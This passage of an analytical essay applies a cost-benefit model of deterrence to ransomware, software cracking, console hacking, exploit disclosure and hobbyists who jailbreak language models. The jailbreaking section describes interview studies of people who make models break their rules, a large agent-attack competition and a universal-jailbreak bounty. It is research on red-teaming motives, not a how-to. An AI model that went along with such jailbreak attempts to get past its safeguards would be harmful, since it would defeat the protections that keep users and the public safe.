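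Suppose an attack used to cost a gang $20,000 and bring in $60,000 on average (these numbers are invented). If income falls to $40,000 and data theft cuts the cost to $10,000, the profit per attack drops from $40,000 to $30,000. But if each attack also takes half as long, the gang can carry out twice as many and make more total profit than before.

The rise in attacks may itself have lowered the share of victims who pay. New gangs may choose poorer targets or steal less valuable data, and when attacks are cheap, it is worth trying victims who will probably refuse. Victims have also learned that paying gets them little. When police took over the LockBit gang's systems in 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete, which Coveware cites as a reason to distrust such promises.

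Some gangs have instead put more work into each victim. Coveware's *Insider threats loom while ransom payment rates plummet* (2025) describes a move away from purely opportunistic attacks and says that one group, Silent Ransom, concentrates on law firms and insurers. Its members telephone employees while pretending to be IT support, and in 2026 they also walked into law offices to reach the computers. Because legal files are confidential, some victims paid very large ransoms. These were the main reason the average payment among Coveware's clients rose by 176% in the second quarter, to $1.88 million. The median fell by half, to $150,000.

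Arrests and seizures have moved people between gangs. LockBit relaunched after the police operation but dropped out of the ten most active gangs in the third quarter of 2026. Researchers suggest that its affiliates, the independent attackers who share ransoms with a gang, had found new partners and did not come back. Gangs also compete for affiliates. The Gentlemen, one of the two largest gangs, offers them 90% of each ransom instead of the usual 70–80%, which makes up for some of the income they lose when victims refuse to pay.

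### Chip cards and locked phones

Payment card fraud is a standard example of displacement. Britain introduced cards with a chip and a PIN in the mid-2000s, which made it harder to use a stolen or copied card in a shop. Fraud in British shops fell, but it rose in sales by internet, phone and post, where the seller cannot check the chip. Thieves also used copies of British cards in countries where shops still relied on the magnetic stripe. Online shopping was growing quickly, so some of the increase in online fraud would have happened without the new cards.

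Phone makers tried to remove the reward for theft. In 2013 Apple introduced Activation Lock, which ties an iPhone to its owner's account so a thief who wipes the phone still cannot set it up for a buyer. Over the following months, police in New York, San Francisco and London recorded fewer iPhone thefts. In New York, thefts of Samsung phones rose, which suggests some thieves chose phones that were easier to resell.

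Thieves can still make money from a locked iPhone by selling its parts, sending it abroad or tricking the owner into revealing the password, and phone theft has become a serious problem in London again. A fall in thefts over a few months is therefore weak evidence that thieves won't find another way to profit from stolen phones.

The decision rule explains why these cases ended differently. A criminal who loses one source of income compares what his best remaining scheme would earn, minus the cost of switching to it, with what he could earn outside crime. If a pharmacy can earn $50,000 a month through its old bank and $30,000 through a new one, while lawful work would pay its owner $5,000, closing the old account will not make him quit. Software sellers had no comparable alternative once every new bank account was likely to fail. To make a profit-seeking criminal quit, a defender has to keep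 his substitute schemes unprofitable too.

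## Prestige in software cracking and hacking groups

The cracking scene, also called the Warez Scene, consists of organised groups that remove copy protection from software and compete to release it first. Some groups do the same with films and music, often before the official release date. Members give their work away, so freezing their bank accounts does not deter them. They take serious legal risks, and their main reward is the admiration of other members.

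### How the scene pays its members

Martin Paul Eve's *Warez* (2021) describes release groups that divide labour much as a small firm would. Suppliers get a product early, crackers disable its protection, and testers check that the copy works. The group then publishes it on topsites, which are private servers with fast connections and huge archives. Couriers race to copy it between topsites, and earn credits that let them download other material. Weekly charts rank couriers and groups by how much they upload, and couriers who miss their quota can lose their accounts.

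Every release comes with a text file that credits the group, usually decorated with text art. Groups also agree on written rules about quality and format, and other members publicly mark releases that break them as bad, or "nuke" them. The rules forbid duplicates, so speed matters a great deal, because a group that finishes second generally gets no credit. In the early days of the Swedish group Fairlight, one founder worked in a computer shop, and a train conductor carried the latest games from him to the group's cracker. Trading cracked software was still legal in Sweden at the time.

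Prestige gets members into better topsites, where they can download almost anything for free. But Eve argues that members care relatively little about the files, since the servers hold more than anyone could watch or play in a lifetime. He makes exceptions for people such as fans of rare music who cannot find it elsewhere. The scene also refuses to deal with sites that charge for access. Leeson and Coyne found a similar contempt for money among fame-seeking hackers, who call people working for large computer companies "Microserfs".

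Members seek admiration from a small audience of experts. In a passage quoted in punctum books' *Out Now*, Eve calls their fame "deliberately limited" and notes that many scene documents condemn people who spread information to outsiders. Unlike the public, other experts can presumably judge how hard a crack was.

Much of Eve's evidence comes from the groups' own announcements, and people who want to impress their peers have a reason to sound uninterested in money. Court records partly support these announcements. One defendant, who had often stayed up until 5 or 6 in the morning looking for new releases to spread, blamed "the illusion of power and fame". Another, Bryan Black, cited the intellectual challenge and the company of like-minded people. But defendants also have a reason to seem addicted or curious rather than greedy. The charts and quotas are better evidence, because members are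 unlikely to have built such an elaborate system for ranking unpaid work unless they cared about the rankings.

### Leeson and Coyne's market for fame

In Leeson and Coyne's model, fame plays the role that price plays in a market. Hackers supply more attacks, or more inventive ones, when they expect more fame. Other hackers enjoy the attacks and applaud more when there are more of them. Fame and hacking therefore rise together for both groups, whereas buyers in an ordinary market want less of something as its price rises.

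Leeson and Coyne draw the two relationships as curves. With straight lines, they become:

fame that hackers require: F = k + s · Q

fame that the audience gives: F = a + r · Q

Q is the quantity of hacking. The cost of hacking, including the risk of punishment, is k, and s is the extra fame that hackers require for each further attack. On the audience's side, a is a starting level of applause and r is how much applause grows with each further attack. The two sides balance when

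Q = (a − k) / (s − r)

The effect of a higher cost depends on whether s or r is larger. In an invented example, suppose s is 2, r is 1, a is 30 and k is 10. The balance is then 20 attacks. If tougher laws raise k to 20, the balance falls to 10 attacks, as intended.

Suppose applause grows faster than the fame hackers require, with s at 1, r at 2, a at 10 and k at 30. The balance is again 20 attacks. If tougher punishment raises k to 40, the balance rises to 30 attacks, because hackers need more fame to make an attack worthwhile and the audience gives that much only when there is more hacking.

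Leeson and Coyne think the first case is more likely. Each further attack is harder for hackers than the last, so they cannot easily supply more, which makes s large. The audience can also respond generously to more hacking, because applause takes almost no effort. Leeson and Coyne conclude that American law probably reduces hacking for fame.

Their first reason is plausible, but the second supports the opposite conclusion. If applause responds strongly to each further attack, r is large, and a large r produces the perverse case they want to rule out. The confusion seems to come from the word "elastic". An elastic applause curve is flat on their diagram, which means that fame hardly grows as hacking increases.

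The cracking scene suggests a better argument for their conclusion. It limits prestige through charts and exclusive servers, and only one courier can top a chart no matter how much the others upload. More activity therefore adds little to the total prestige, which keeps r small.

In the perverse case, hackers would probably never reach the new balance. In the example, 20 attacks earn 50 units of fame. Once k rises to 40, that much fame justifies only 10 attacks, for which the audience gives only 30 units. Even the first attack now requires about 40, so hacking stops. To reach the predicted 30 attacks, hackers would have to increase their output before they received the extra fame. Higher costs therefore probably reduce hacking in both cases, at least if hackers respond to the fame that recent attacks have earned.

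All of this assumes that raising the cost of an attack does not change how much the audience admires it. That is reasonable for a longer prison sentence, which does not make an attack any cleverer, but less so for a better lock, which can also raise the attack's prestige. A technical defence deters people who want fame only if it adds more to the cost of an attack than to its prestige. In the first example, a lock that added 10 to the cost and 15 to the applause would increase the number of attacks from 20 to 25.

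### Does a harder lock attract crackers?

Denuvo, a commercial protection that publishers have used for PC games since 2014, offers a rough test of whether difficulty attracts crackers. It has a reputation for being hard to crack, and players can see roughly when each game is cracked.

Difficulty discouraged some crackers. In January 2016, the founder of 3DM, a Chinese cracking group, said its cracker had nearly given up on the game *Just Cause 3*, and predicted that within two years there might be no free games left to play. But a year later another group, CPY, cracked *Resident Evil 7* within a week of its release. In the early 2020s, most new Denuvo cracks came from one person using the name Empress, who worked outside the scene, had a large public following and asked fans for donations.

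These episodes fit the idea that hard protection leaves a few experts whose prestige rises as others drop out. To see why this might happen, suppose a crack takes 300 hours and a cracker values the credit for being first at 400 hours of his time. With one equally good rival, he has an even chance of winning, so his expected reward is worth only 200 hours and he should give up. If the rival gives up instead, he can expect the full reward and the work is worthwhile. Difficulty can therefore drive out most crackers while making the race more attractive to those who remain. But a handful of cases cannot show how common this is, and Empress may have wanted the donations as well as the following.

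The best measurements are of publishers' revenue. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 Denuvo-protected games released on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and December 2022. According to WN Hub's *Study* (2024), a game cracked in its first week earned about 20% less than it would have if the protection had held. The loss fell to 5% if the crack came after six weeks and to almost nothing after 12. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* notes that he had to estimate sales from user reviews and player counts, so the percentages are rough.

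For a game that would earn $10 million if it were never cracked, delaying a crack from the first week to six weeks after launch would save about $1.5 million. A publisher therefore does not need to deter crackers permanently. TechSpot describes Denuvo as a stopgap for the period around a game's launch.

Volckmann also found that crackers did not break expensive or highly rated games any faster than others, heise online's *Games* reports. If they gained prestige mainly from the quality of the game, they should have cracked the best-reviewed games first. Perhaps they care more about defeating the protection than about the game itself. They might also try most new games and succeed first wherever the protection happens to be weakest, which would produce the same result.

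Volckmann's method similarly relies on what he calls "the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked", in a passage quoted by TweakTown, to estimate lost revenue. If crackers had concentrated on the games with the most eager buyers, the games cracked early would have been unusual and the comparison would be less reliable. His sample also ends in 2022, so it cannot show how long the protection held in 2025 or 2026, or whether more people were able to break it by then.

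### What arrests did

Leeson and Coyne's model predicts that punishment will reduce activity done for fame. Police have acted against the cracking scene several times, and it has so far come back each time.

In December 2001, the US Customs Service raided members of several release groups in Operation Buccaneer. eWeek reports that agents served 37 search warrants after a 15-month investigation. The main target was DrinkOrDie, which claimed to have released Windows 95 two weeks before Microsoft did. According to customs officials, its members included corporate executives, university network administrators, students and government workers, so many of them had careers to lose. The US Department of Justice's *Operation Buccaneer* calls the case the first federal prosecution to successfully target the suppliers, crackers and leaders of several top groups. One of DrinkOrDie's leaders received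 46 months in prison.

Investigators then turned to the servers. In 2004, Operation Fastlink included more than 120 searches in 12 countries, many of them aimed at topsites on university networks. The operation led to over 60 felony convictions in the United States. The following year, an FBI agent ran two topsites as a trap. The sites held 11 terabytes of material and attracted well-known groups.

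Eve quotes an analysis by Jonathan Basamanowicz of the people convicted after the 2005 operation.

| Role | Average sentence |
|---|---|
| Group administrator | 22 months |
| Supplier | 18 months |
| Topsite operator | 17.4 months |
| Tester | 15.5 months |
| Courier | 4.5 months |
| Cracker | apparently no prison sentences |

The testers' average comes from only two people. The courts' leniency toward crackers is more surprising, because Eve considers crackers and suppliers the hardest members to replace. If courts elsewhere were as lenient toward crackers, these cases would have done little to deter the people whose skill the groups most needed.

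The next big operation, in August 2020, targeted the SPARKS group, which released films and television programmes. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Acting U.S. Attorney Announces Federal Charges And International Operation To Dismantle Online Piracy Group*, members deceived wholesalers into giving them discs before the release date, copied the discs and put distinctive tags in the filenames. They allegedly also uploaded photographs of the original packaging to show that the copies were authentic. Authorities in the United States and 18 other countries took dozens of servers offline.

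A public database recorded 1,944 new releases on 19 August 2020 but only 168 a week later, the day after the first raids. The arrest of a few people could not explain a 91% fall. TorrentFreak's *Alleged SPARKS Member ‘Raid’ Pleads Not Guilty to Piracy Charges* reports that topsites around the world began shutting down once it became clear that police were acting. Most of the fall was therefore probably due to people who had gone into hiding and could easily return.

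An announcement circulated in the scene soon afterwards, giving advice on securing servers and promising that the scene would "thrive again". Eve writes that after every raid the scene has resumed work almost exactly as before, but with tighter security. The two daily counts cannot show how long the recovery took in 2020 or which members never returned.

The punishment that followed may not have frightened many people. Jonatan Correa, one of the three men charged, pleaded guilty and received three years and three months of supervised release, the first three months in community confinement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. In Becker's terms, a large international operation had temporarily raised the chance of getting caught, but the penalty in this case was modest.

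Arrest can lower a cracker's status among peers, in addition to any legal penalty. It added to Kevin Mitnick's fame, but members of the cracking scene often treat getting caught as a sign of incompetence, and one cracker remarked that only "peasants get caught". Suspicion of helping the police is worse. After Operation Buccaneer, according to a scene notice, most sites removed a member accused of informing. Members caught in a raid can therefore lose the audience they wanted to impress, even if a court treats them leniently.

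Members' wish for recognition also helps the police find them. Eve thinks many members are caught because they cannot resist showing off, sometimes to an undercover officer. A member can reduce the risk by saying less about his work, but he then gets less credit for it.

### Wasted work and a lost audience

Publishers can waste crackers' effort even if their protection can be broken. Volckmann suggests that they could remove Denuvo after about 12 weeks at little cost, because most of the revenue at risk has come in by then. Someone who had spent those 12 weeks trying to break it would have nothing left to crack. Changing the protection every few weeks could have a similar effect, if each change forced crackers to start again. Someone who enjoys the puzzle for its own sake would mind this less than someone seeking status.

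Leeson and Coyne also suggest that a government could ban hackers' magazines, forums and mailing lists to make it harder for hackers to celebrate one another's attacks. They acknowledge that such bans would violate civil liberties. Bans would probably also achieve little against the cracking scene, whose members already meet on private servers. The FBI's fake topsites posed a more direct threat, because members could no longer be sure who was watching when they showed off their work.

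Shutting down servers can also encourage members to take part. Groups cannot simply release old material again after police seize an archive, because the rules forbid duplicates. Eve suggests that the surviving copies then become scarcer, so access to them brings more prestige, which may motivate members. He does not measure this effect, and it would disappear if police seized every copy.

A feat also earns less prestige when it becomes too easy. Couriers race to move releases between servers, and some use programs that do it automatically. This seems to be widespread, but other members generally frown on it and sometimes post false announcements to catch the programs. Winning with such a program presumably shows little about a courier's skill. Making an attack easier might therefore put off some people who want status, but it would be a poor defence because it would help everyone who wants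 the result.

Raising the price of equipment would do little to deter hackers. Leeson and Coyne list a computer, an internet connection and electricity as most of what a hacker has to pay for, and many damaging attacks need little training. They think few people hack for fame mainly because few want to be famous among hackers.

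## Curiosity, challenge and hobbyist jailbreakers

Some attackers would carry on even if nobody were watching, because they enjoy trying to break something.

### Interviews with people who attack language models

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who tried to make language models break their rules. The researchers first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each to suggest others. Some interviewees worked for Microsoft or Google, and one did inventory at a cannabis farm. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, and lasted almost an hour on average. The researchers invited participants to share their screens and attack a model as they talked.

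Most participants attacked models in their own time because they enjoyed it. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Another described falling into a "trance state" of trial and error and spending an hour or two on a question he had not meant to explore. A third challenged friends and family to get a model to suggest cannibalism or explain how to raise the dead. Many also worried about what might happen if nobody tested the models openly, and one wanted to show that the head of OpenAI did not have the models under control.

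Curiosity was rarely the only motive. Many participants mentioned the credit they got for sharing a good example online, and one hoped someone would hire him to do this work. But they were careful not to claim other people's ideas, which suggests they valued their standing in the group as well as attention from strangers.

Inie and colleagues describe the activity as non-malicious, but their method made that conclusion almost inevitable. They looked for people who shared their jailbreaks openly, and few such people would tell a researcher that they planned a crime. The interviews therefore explain why some people jailbreak models for pleasure, but they don't show how common such people are among all jailbreakers.

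The attacks were also easy. Apart from the professionals, most participants spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each one. Nobody can tell from these interviews how many would have continued if a jailbreak had taken weeks.

Attacking models has since become an ordinary job for some people. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who build or use collections of prompts for testing models. Some had started because they wanted to study jailbreaks already in use, and others because they saw a technical or regulatory gap. These are professionals, so their motives may differ from hobbyists'.

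The hobby has grown too. One interviewee in 2022–23 thought the active core was about a dozen people on Twitter. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in a single public competition in 2025 made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. The competition offered cash prizes, so not everyone took part out of curiosity.

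### Difficulty and tedium

For someone who enjoys jailbreaking, the effect of an extra hour of work depends on whether that hour is interesting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hobbyist values a successful jailbreak at $20 and an interesting hour at $10, and that a boring hour costs him $15. An easy jailbreak takes one interesting hour and works nine times in ten, so the attempt is worth $28 to him.

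A better safeguard might turn this into three absorbing hours with an even chance of success. The attempt would then be worth $40, making the model a more attractive target. If the developer instead kept the original safeguard but banned his accounts, and he had to spend two boring hours opening new ones, the attempt would be worth −$2 and he would stop. He would also stop if someone offered him a lawful puzzle worth more than $40.

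Hobbyists presumably enjoy a challenge for only so long. If a harder safeguard is absorbing for the first three hours and boring for the next 20, it still deters them. A moderate obstacle may therefore attract hobbyists while a severe one drives most of them away. The interviews fit this account, but no one in them compared easy and hard safeguards or measured the effect of account bans.

Participants told Inie and colleagues that a prompt that works today may fail tomorrow, because developers keep changing the models. When a prompt stops working, a hobbyist gets a new puzzle, while a thief who relied on it would lose what he had invested in it.

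### Linux on the PlayStation

A defender can remove the reason for an attack instead of making the attack harder or duller. Console makers have tested this idea, partly by accident. They often sell the machine cheaply and earn their money from games, so they block software they have not approved. This annoys both pirates who want to run copied games and hobbyists who want to run Linux, a free operating system, or their own programs, known as homebrew.

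In *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*, Michael Steil (2005), who worked on bringing Linux to the first Xbox, argued that Microsoft took a risk by using one security system to block Linux users, homebrew developers and pirates. He pointed out that this gave the three groups a common target, although they otherwise had little in common. Sony officially supported Linux on the rival PlayStation 2, so Linux enthusiasts left that console alone, although pirates still broke its security.

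Sony launched the PlayStation 3 in 2006 with a feature called OtherOS, which let owners install Linux. In September 2009 it began selling a slimmer model without the feature. In January 2010 a hacker named George Hotz broke into a protected layer of the console's software, though his method was unreliable. Sony then removed OtherOS from older consoles through an update that owners needed for online play. In August a company announced PSJailbreak, a USB device that let owners run both homebrew and copied games. In December a group called fail0verflow showed how to defeat the console's security.

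Members of the group blamed Sony. Bushing, Sven and colleagues (2010), in *Console Hacking 2010*, told a hacker conference that OtherOS had deterred attacks because people who could already run their own programs had no reason to break the console. They said that removing it had angered its users, who were hackers.

Steil supported them with a comparison at the same talk. The PlayStation 3 had lasted about four years before it was hacked, while the Wii was hacked within a month and the Xbox 360 within 12 months. But measured from when Sony first sold a version without Linux, the PlayStation 3 also lasted only 12 months. He added that correlation is not causation.

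The group's explanation is more plausible because the console's security was weak, so a strong design is unlikely to be the reason it survived so long. For example, the console encrypted every part of its hard drive with the same key, and Bushing and colleagues described how an owner could trick it into decrypting any part of the drive.

Piracy is a better rival explanation. Steil's *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010) concedes that a company selling a device hacked the console first and that piracy seems to have been a key motive. One reader commented that a product like PSJailbreak takes months to develop, so its makers were probably not reacting to Sony's decision. Another said he had developed a hack for piracy and had added restrictions on copied games only to protect himself. Hackers who say they only want Linux may also be saying so to protect themselves.

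A defender of the hackers replied that piracy was already possible with PSJailbreak, yet people were still working to bring OtherOS back. This shows that some of them wanted Linux, but it doesn't show that they would have left the console alone if Sony had kept OtherOS.

The order of events allows another reading. Hotz began after the slim model appeared but before Sony removed Linux from the older consoles, and one commenter thought he did it because nobody had succeeded before. According to the same comments, he used OtherOS, the feature that kept other hackers content, to find his way in.

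A console can also go unhacked for a while because hobbyists are busy with a more interesting one. Nintendo's GameCube lasted 12 months despite rather weak security. *Playstation 3 Hacking* attributes this to the simultaneous release of the more powerful Xbox, which occupied much of the hacker community.

### The Xbox One

Microsoft went further than Sony with the Xbox One, released in 2013. Its developer mode let owners install their own programs, including emulators, which run games made for older machines. Commenters on Hacker News believe this removed a major incentive to hack the console, and slides from the University of Waterloo also suggest developer mode as a compromise that may delay hacks.

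Microsoft's engineers credited their design for the lack of piracy on the Xbox One. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) described custom hardware that treated data from the hard drive and even from memory as untrustworthy. He said that the Xbox One had not been cracked for piracy in almost six years. He wrongly said the same of the PlayStation 4, on which hackers were running copied games by 2018 if the console had older system software.

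In March 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated Bliss, an attack that TechSpot (2026) calls the first public, reproducible breach of the Xbox One's hardware-level defences. Gaasedelen briefly lowered the voltage inside the console's chip at two precise moments during startup. The first drop made the processor skip the step that set up memory protection. The second disrupted a copying operation and let him run his own code.

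Hacking the Xbox One took a great deal of work. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, quotes an account of how Gaasedelen had to develop new tools because he could not see what was happening inside the console. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the number of restarts needed to find the right timing at between about 100,000 and several million. A machine can presumably do most of these restarts, and automating them can keep a hobbyist interested in a task that would be too tedious to do by hand.

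Microsoft cannot fix the flaw with an update because the attack targets start-up code permanently built into the chip. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) reports that the method works only on the original version of the console and is impractical for widespread use.

The 12-year delay has at least three possible explanations: the design was strong, developer mode satisfied some hobbyists, and there was less to gain from an attack. *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026), a blog post, argues for the last, claiming that nobody cared enough about the console to spend months on it. A Hacker News commenter similarly argues that pirates and cheaters could go elsewhere. Because all three conditions applied to the same console, we can't tell from this case how much each contributed.

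Developer mode gives owners the use of the machine, but it cannot satisfy people who want to defeat the protection itself. Many people who attack language models have this motive. One participant told Inie and colleagues that he understood red teaming as getting a model to do something its creators did not want. An unrestricted model would give him nothing to break, though it would be useful to someone who only wanted the output.

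### Contests and bounties

A contest gives people who hack out of curiosity or for the challenge something they are allowed to break. Wible's *A Site Where Hackers Are Welcome* (*Yale Law Journal*, 2003) proposed that companies hold regular "hack-in" days. A company would set up a dummy website without sensitive information and invite hackers to break in. The organisers would verify the hackers' identities but let them compete under pseudonyms. A public ranking would list the best 100 or 200.

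Wible designed the contests for people who seek challenge and bragging rights, and expected them to have little effect on thieves or political activists. He argued that threats alone may fail to deter challenge seekers because evading punishment becomes part of the challenge. He would still keep the criminal law. Anyone who entered a contest and later broke into a computer illegally, or who attacked a participating company, would face up to double the usual penalty.

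That rule might discourage some of the hackers he wanted to attract. A hacker who was unsure whether he could give up illegal break-ins would have to reveal his identity and accept a higher penalty if he broke the law again. Someone who already obeyed the law would risk nothing by entering, so the contests could mostly attract people who wouldn't have broken in illegally anyway.

Contests might even increase illegal hacking. Wible noted that companies already held occasional contests to advertise security products, and that one contest attracted almost 20,000 attacks. He worried that these events made people interested in hacking and then left them with nothing lawful to attack until the next one, so he proposed holding them frequently. The number of entries in his day and in 2025 shows that lawful contests are popular, but not whether the entrants would otherwise have attacked something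 else.

AI developers now pay for some of this work through bounties, which are rewards for reporting a weakness. In its *Agent bio bug bounty call* (2025), OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on nearly all forbidden requests. OpenAI selected the participants and made them sign a non-disclosure agreement.

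Secrecy keeps the method away from people who would misuse it, but it also reduces the reward for anyone who wants to explain a clever solution. Wible would also have required winners to keep their methods secret, but describes how the Princeton professor Edward Felten gave up the prize in a contest to break music copy protection so that he could publish his method. A bounty also doesn't suit someone who wants to play for an hour one evening, because they have to apply first and may never be accepted. An open contest with a dummy target would suit them better.

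### Warnings, advertisements and arrests

Casual offenders often have little invested in an attack, so a reminder that it is illegal might be enough to stop them. Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, tested this on real intruders. They connected computers to the internet solely to be attacked, and some displayed a warning once an intruder got in.

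The first experiment used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 break-ins, and the second used 502 and recorded 3,768. The warning shortened intruders' visits, but it did not make them leave at once or reduce the number of break-ins. On repeat visits, the effect was weaker when the computer had a fast connection, perhaps because these machines were more useful to the intruders and so worth a greater risk.

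The warning appeared only after the intruder had broken in, which may be too late to change the decision to attack. The researchers also could not know what the intruders wanted. Some were probably curious, but others may have been looking for computers to use in moneymaking schemes.

Booters are websites that sell attacks for hire. Many of their customers are casual users, such as gamers who want to knock an opponent offline. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) compared five years of attack records with the dates of police operations and court cases, and used a statistical model to estimate how many attacks would have taken place without them.

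| Event | Effect on attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Well-publicised court cases | No consistent effect | – |
| Closure of individual booters | Fell | A short time |
| Closure of the booter market on HackForums, 2016 | Fell | 13 weeks worldwide, longer in some countries |
| FBI seizures and arrests, December 2018 | Fell by about a third | At least 10 weeks |
| British police advertisements, December 2017 to June 2018 | Stopped growing in Britain while they rose in the United States | During the campaign |

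Some other measurements of the 2018 operation suggest that its effect lasted less than ten weeks. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) examined a larger international operation that began in December 2022 and found that the first wave of seizures reduced attacks worldwide by 20–40%, for about six weeks at most. A second wave the following year made little difference. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day. Their new addresses attracted 80–90% fewer visitors, so apparently many customers either switched to another booter or did not bother to follow the old one.

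Court cases may have had little effect because gamers never hear about a booter operator's sentence, or think it has nothing to do with customers like them.

The British advertisements reached such customers more directly. When someone in Britain searched Google for a booter, an advertisement from the National Crime Agency warned that these attacks were illegal. The person had probably spent only a few minutes on the idea and could easily drop it. Some may not have known that hiring a booter was a crime, so the warning could change their minds even if the real risk of arrest stayed the same.

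The police did not choose at random who would see the advertisements, so something else may have held back attacks in Britain during those six months. A trial that showed the warning to only some of the people searching for booters would give a clearer answer.

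## How criminals and others reuse what hobbyists and researchers publish

A hobbyist who breaks a system for pleasure or credit usually tells other people how he did it, because nobody can admire or learn from a trick he keeps secret. His readers may include thieves who would never have done the work themselves. So a defence that is too much work for any thief to break can still fail to keep thieves out once someone with another motive breaks it and publishes the method.

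### Discovery cost and copying cost

The decision rule has so far had a single cost, c, but an attacker often has two to choose from. The discovery cost, D, covers finding a weakness and turning it into a working method. The copying cost, K, covers getting hold of someone else's method, adapting it and running it. He will pay whichever is lower, so he attacks when

p · V − min(D, K) − q · F > u

Until somebody publishes or sells a method, there is nothing to copy and K is in effect infinite.

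Suppose, with invented figures, that a thief expects an attack to bring in $3,000. This example ignores the risk of arrest and his other options. Discovering a method costs him $2,000, so he makes $1,000. The defender then strengthens the system until discovery costs $10,000, and the thief gives up. A hobbyist who enjoys the puzzle solves it over a winter and posts a method that costs $100 to copy. The thief now makes $2,900, nearly three times his original profit. Raising the discovery cost to $100,000 would not deter him, because he can copy the posted method.

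Repairing the weakness reduces the thief's income, but cheap copying makes repair a weaker deterrent. If he had to spend $2,000 on his own research, a repair that protected just over a third of his potential victims would make the attack unprofitable. If copying cost him $100, the repair would have to protect about 97% of them.

A defender who tried to discourage the hobbyists instead would have to discourage nearly all of them. If 200 people work independently and each has a 1% chance of solving the puzzle, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If half of them quit, the chance is still about 63%.

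People who find flaws for money prefer to keep them secret. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, report that buyers sometimes pay for a secret exploit in instalments, which stop once the flaw is patched. Once a method is public, its price falls sharply. On the Russian criminal market that Allodi infiltrated, a seller wanted $3,000 for a Windows exploit. The administrators blocked the sale because code demonstrating the flaw was already public and they expected the exploit itself to follow within a day or so.

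### Attacks before and after disclosure

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the product's maker knows of it or has fixed it. In a study first published in 2012, Bilge and Dumitras looked for attacks that used such flaws in Symantec's records from 11 million computers between 2008 and 2011. They took malicious files that exploited known flaws and checked when each file had first appeared on a customer's machine. Attackers had used 18 of the flaws for an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed them publicly.

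Most of these early attacks were small, with 15 of the 18 flaws affecting fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, Symantec recorded between 183 and 85,000 more malicious files a day exploiting the flaws, and Bilge and Dumitras estimate that attacks increased by up to 100,000-fold. Some of the files were probably repackaged versions of the same exploit, but Bilge and Dumitras doubt that this explains the whole increase. They think other criminals were copying exploits that had already worked.

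The two costs would explain this pattern. Someone who has paid for a secret exploit has a reason to use it sparingly, since any victim might expose it. Someone who copies a published exploit has no such investment to protect.

The size of the increase is less certain. Bilge and Dumitras could find early attacks only if the files matched signatures that Symantec wrote later, so they probably missed some, which makes the rise look steeper. A growing number of attacks may also have led someone to notice and disclose a flaw, rather than the disclosure leading to more attacks. And because attackers were using all 18 flaws before they were disclosed, these cases cannot show what happens when a researcher announces one that nobody has exploited.

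Among other flaws disclosed in those years that attackers later exploited, 42% were attacked within 30 days. This shows that some criminals read disclosures closely. The figure leaves out flaws that attackers never used, so it does not measure the chance that a newly disclosed flaw will be attacked.

Comparing flaws with and without published exploit code can also mislead, because researchers and criminals are both drawn to popular software. In a hypothetical set of 100 flaws in popular programs and 100 in obscure ones, attackers exploit half of the popular group and 5% of the obscure group, whether or not anyone publishes code. If researchers publish code for 80 of the popular flaws and 20 of the obscure ones, attackers will exploit 41% of the flaws with published code and 14% of those without. Publication would appear to almost triple the risk even though it had no effect.

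Criminal sellers rely on public knowledge. In a random sample of posts from the Russian market, Allodi found adverts for 35 exploits whose type he could identify. Thirty-four targeted flaws that were already public. The other was supposedly a zero-day, and he saw no sign that anyone had bought it. Between 2010 and 2017, exploits came to be sold sooner after the flaws they targeted were disclosed. Mass attackers also keep old exploits for years, so sellers seem to have adopted few new flaws, but more quickly.

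Researchers sometimes describe a flaw but withhold the code, so anyone who wants to copy the attack still has to do some of the work. If language models make writing exploits as cheap as Carlini and colleagues expect, the description may soon be almost as useful to an attacker as the code.

### Borrowed programs

Attackers save more work by copying a complete program than by copying a single exploit. In the autumn of 2016, Mirai's makers posted its source code on HackForums. Mirai hijacked home routers and security cameras and used them to flood websites with traffic. Other people quickly set up their own versions. About three weeks after the release, a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach for much of a day. In November another version disrupted the internet connections of about 900,000 Deutsche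 Telekom customers.

Mirai's makers had used their botnet to make money. They apparently released its code so that having a copy would no longer point to them, rather than to get credit for a discovery. Criminals may therefore publish their code too, if they fear arrest more than competition. The original botnet had already carried out some of the largest attacks on record, so the release mattered mainly because it let many more people launch similar attacks. These people had to compete for the same vulnerable devices, which limited how large each new botnet could grow.

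Security researchers also release attack tools so that defenders can test their own systems. *Advanced Pasta Threat* (Litvak, 2020) maps who else uses them. According to Information Security Buzz (2020), Litvak compiled data on 129 free tools and searched malware samples and security reports for signs of their use. The users included low-level gangs, skilled financial criminals and groups working for states.

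Free tools probably matter most to the gangs. A gang without programmers may be unable to attack at all without free tools. A state can pay programmers to write its own, so a free tool saves it some money. The map can't confirm this, because it records only which groups used a tool and not what they would have done without it.

Charging for a tool does not reliably keep it from attackers either. MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020), part of a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes how attackers steal software licences and crack trial versions. It lists Cobalt Strike, which companies buy to simulate attacks on themselves, among the commercial tools attackers acquire. The entry's examples, as updated in May 2026, include an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems in which the attackers used publicly available tools.

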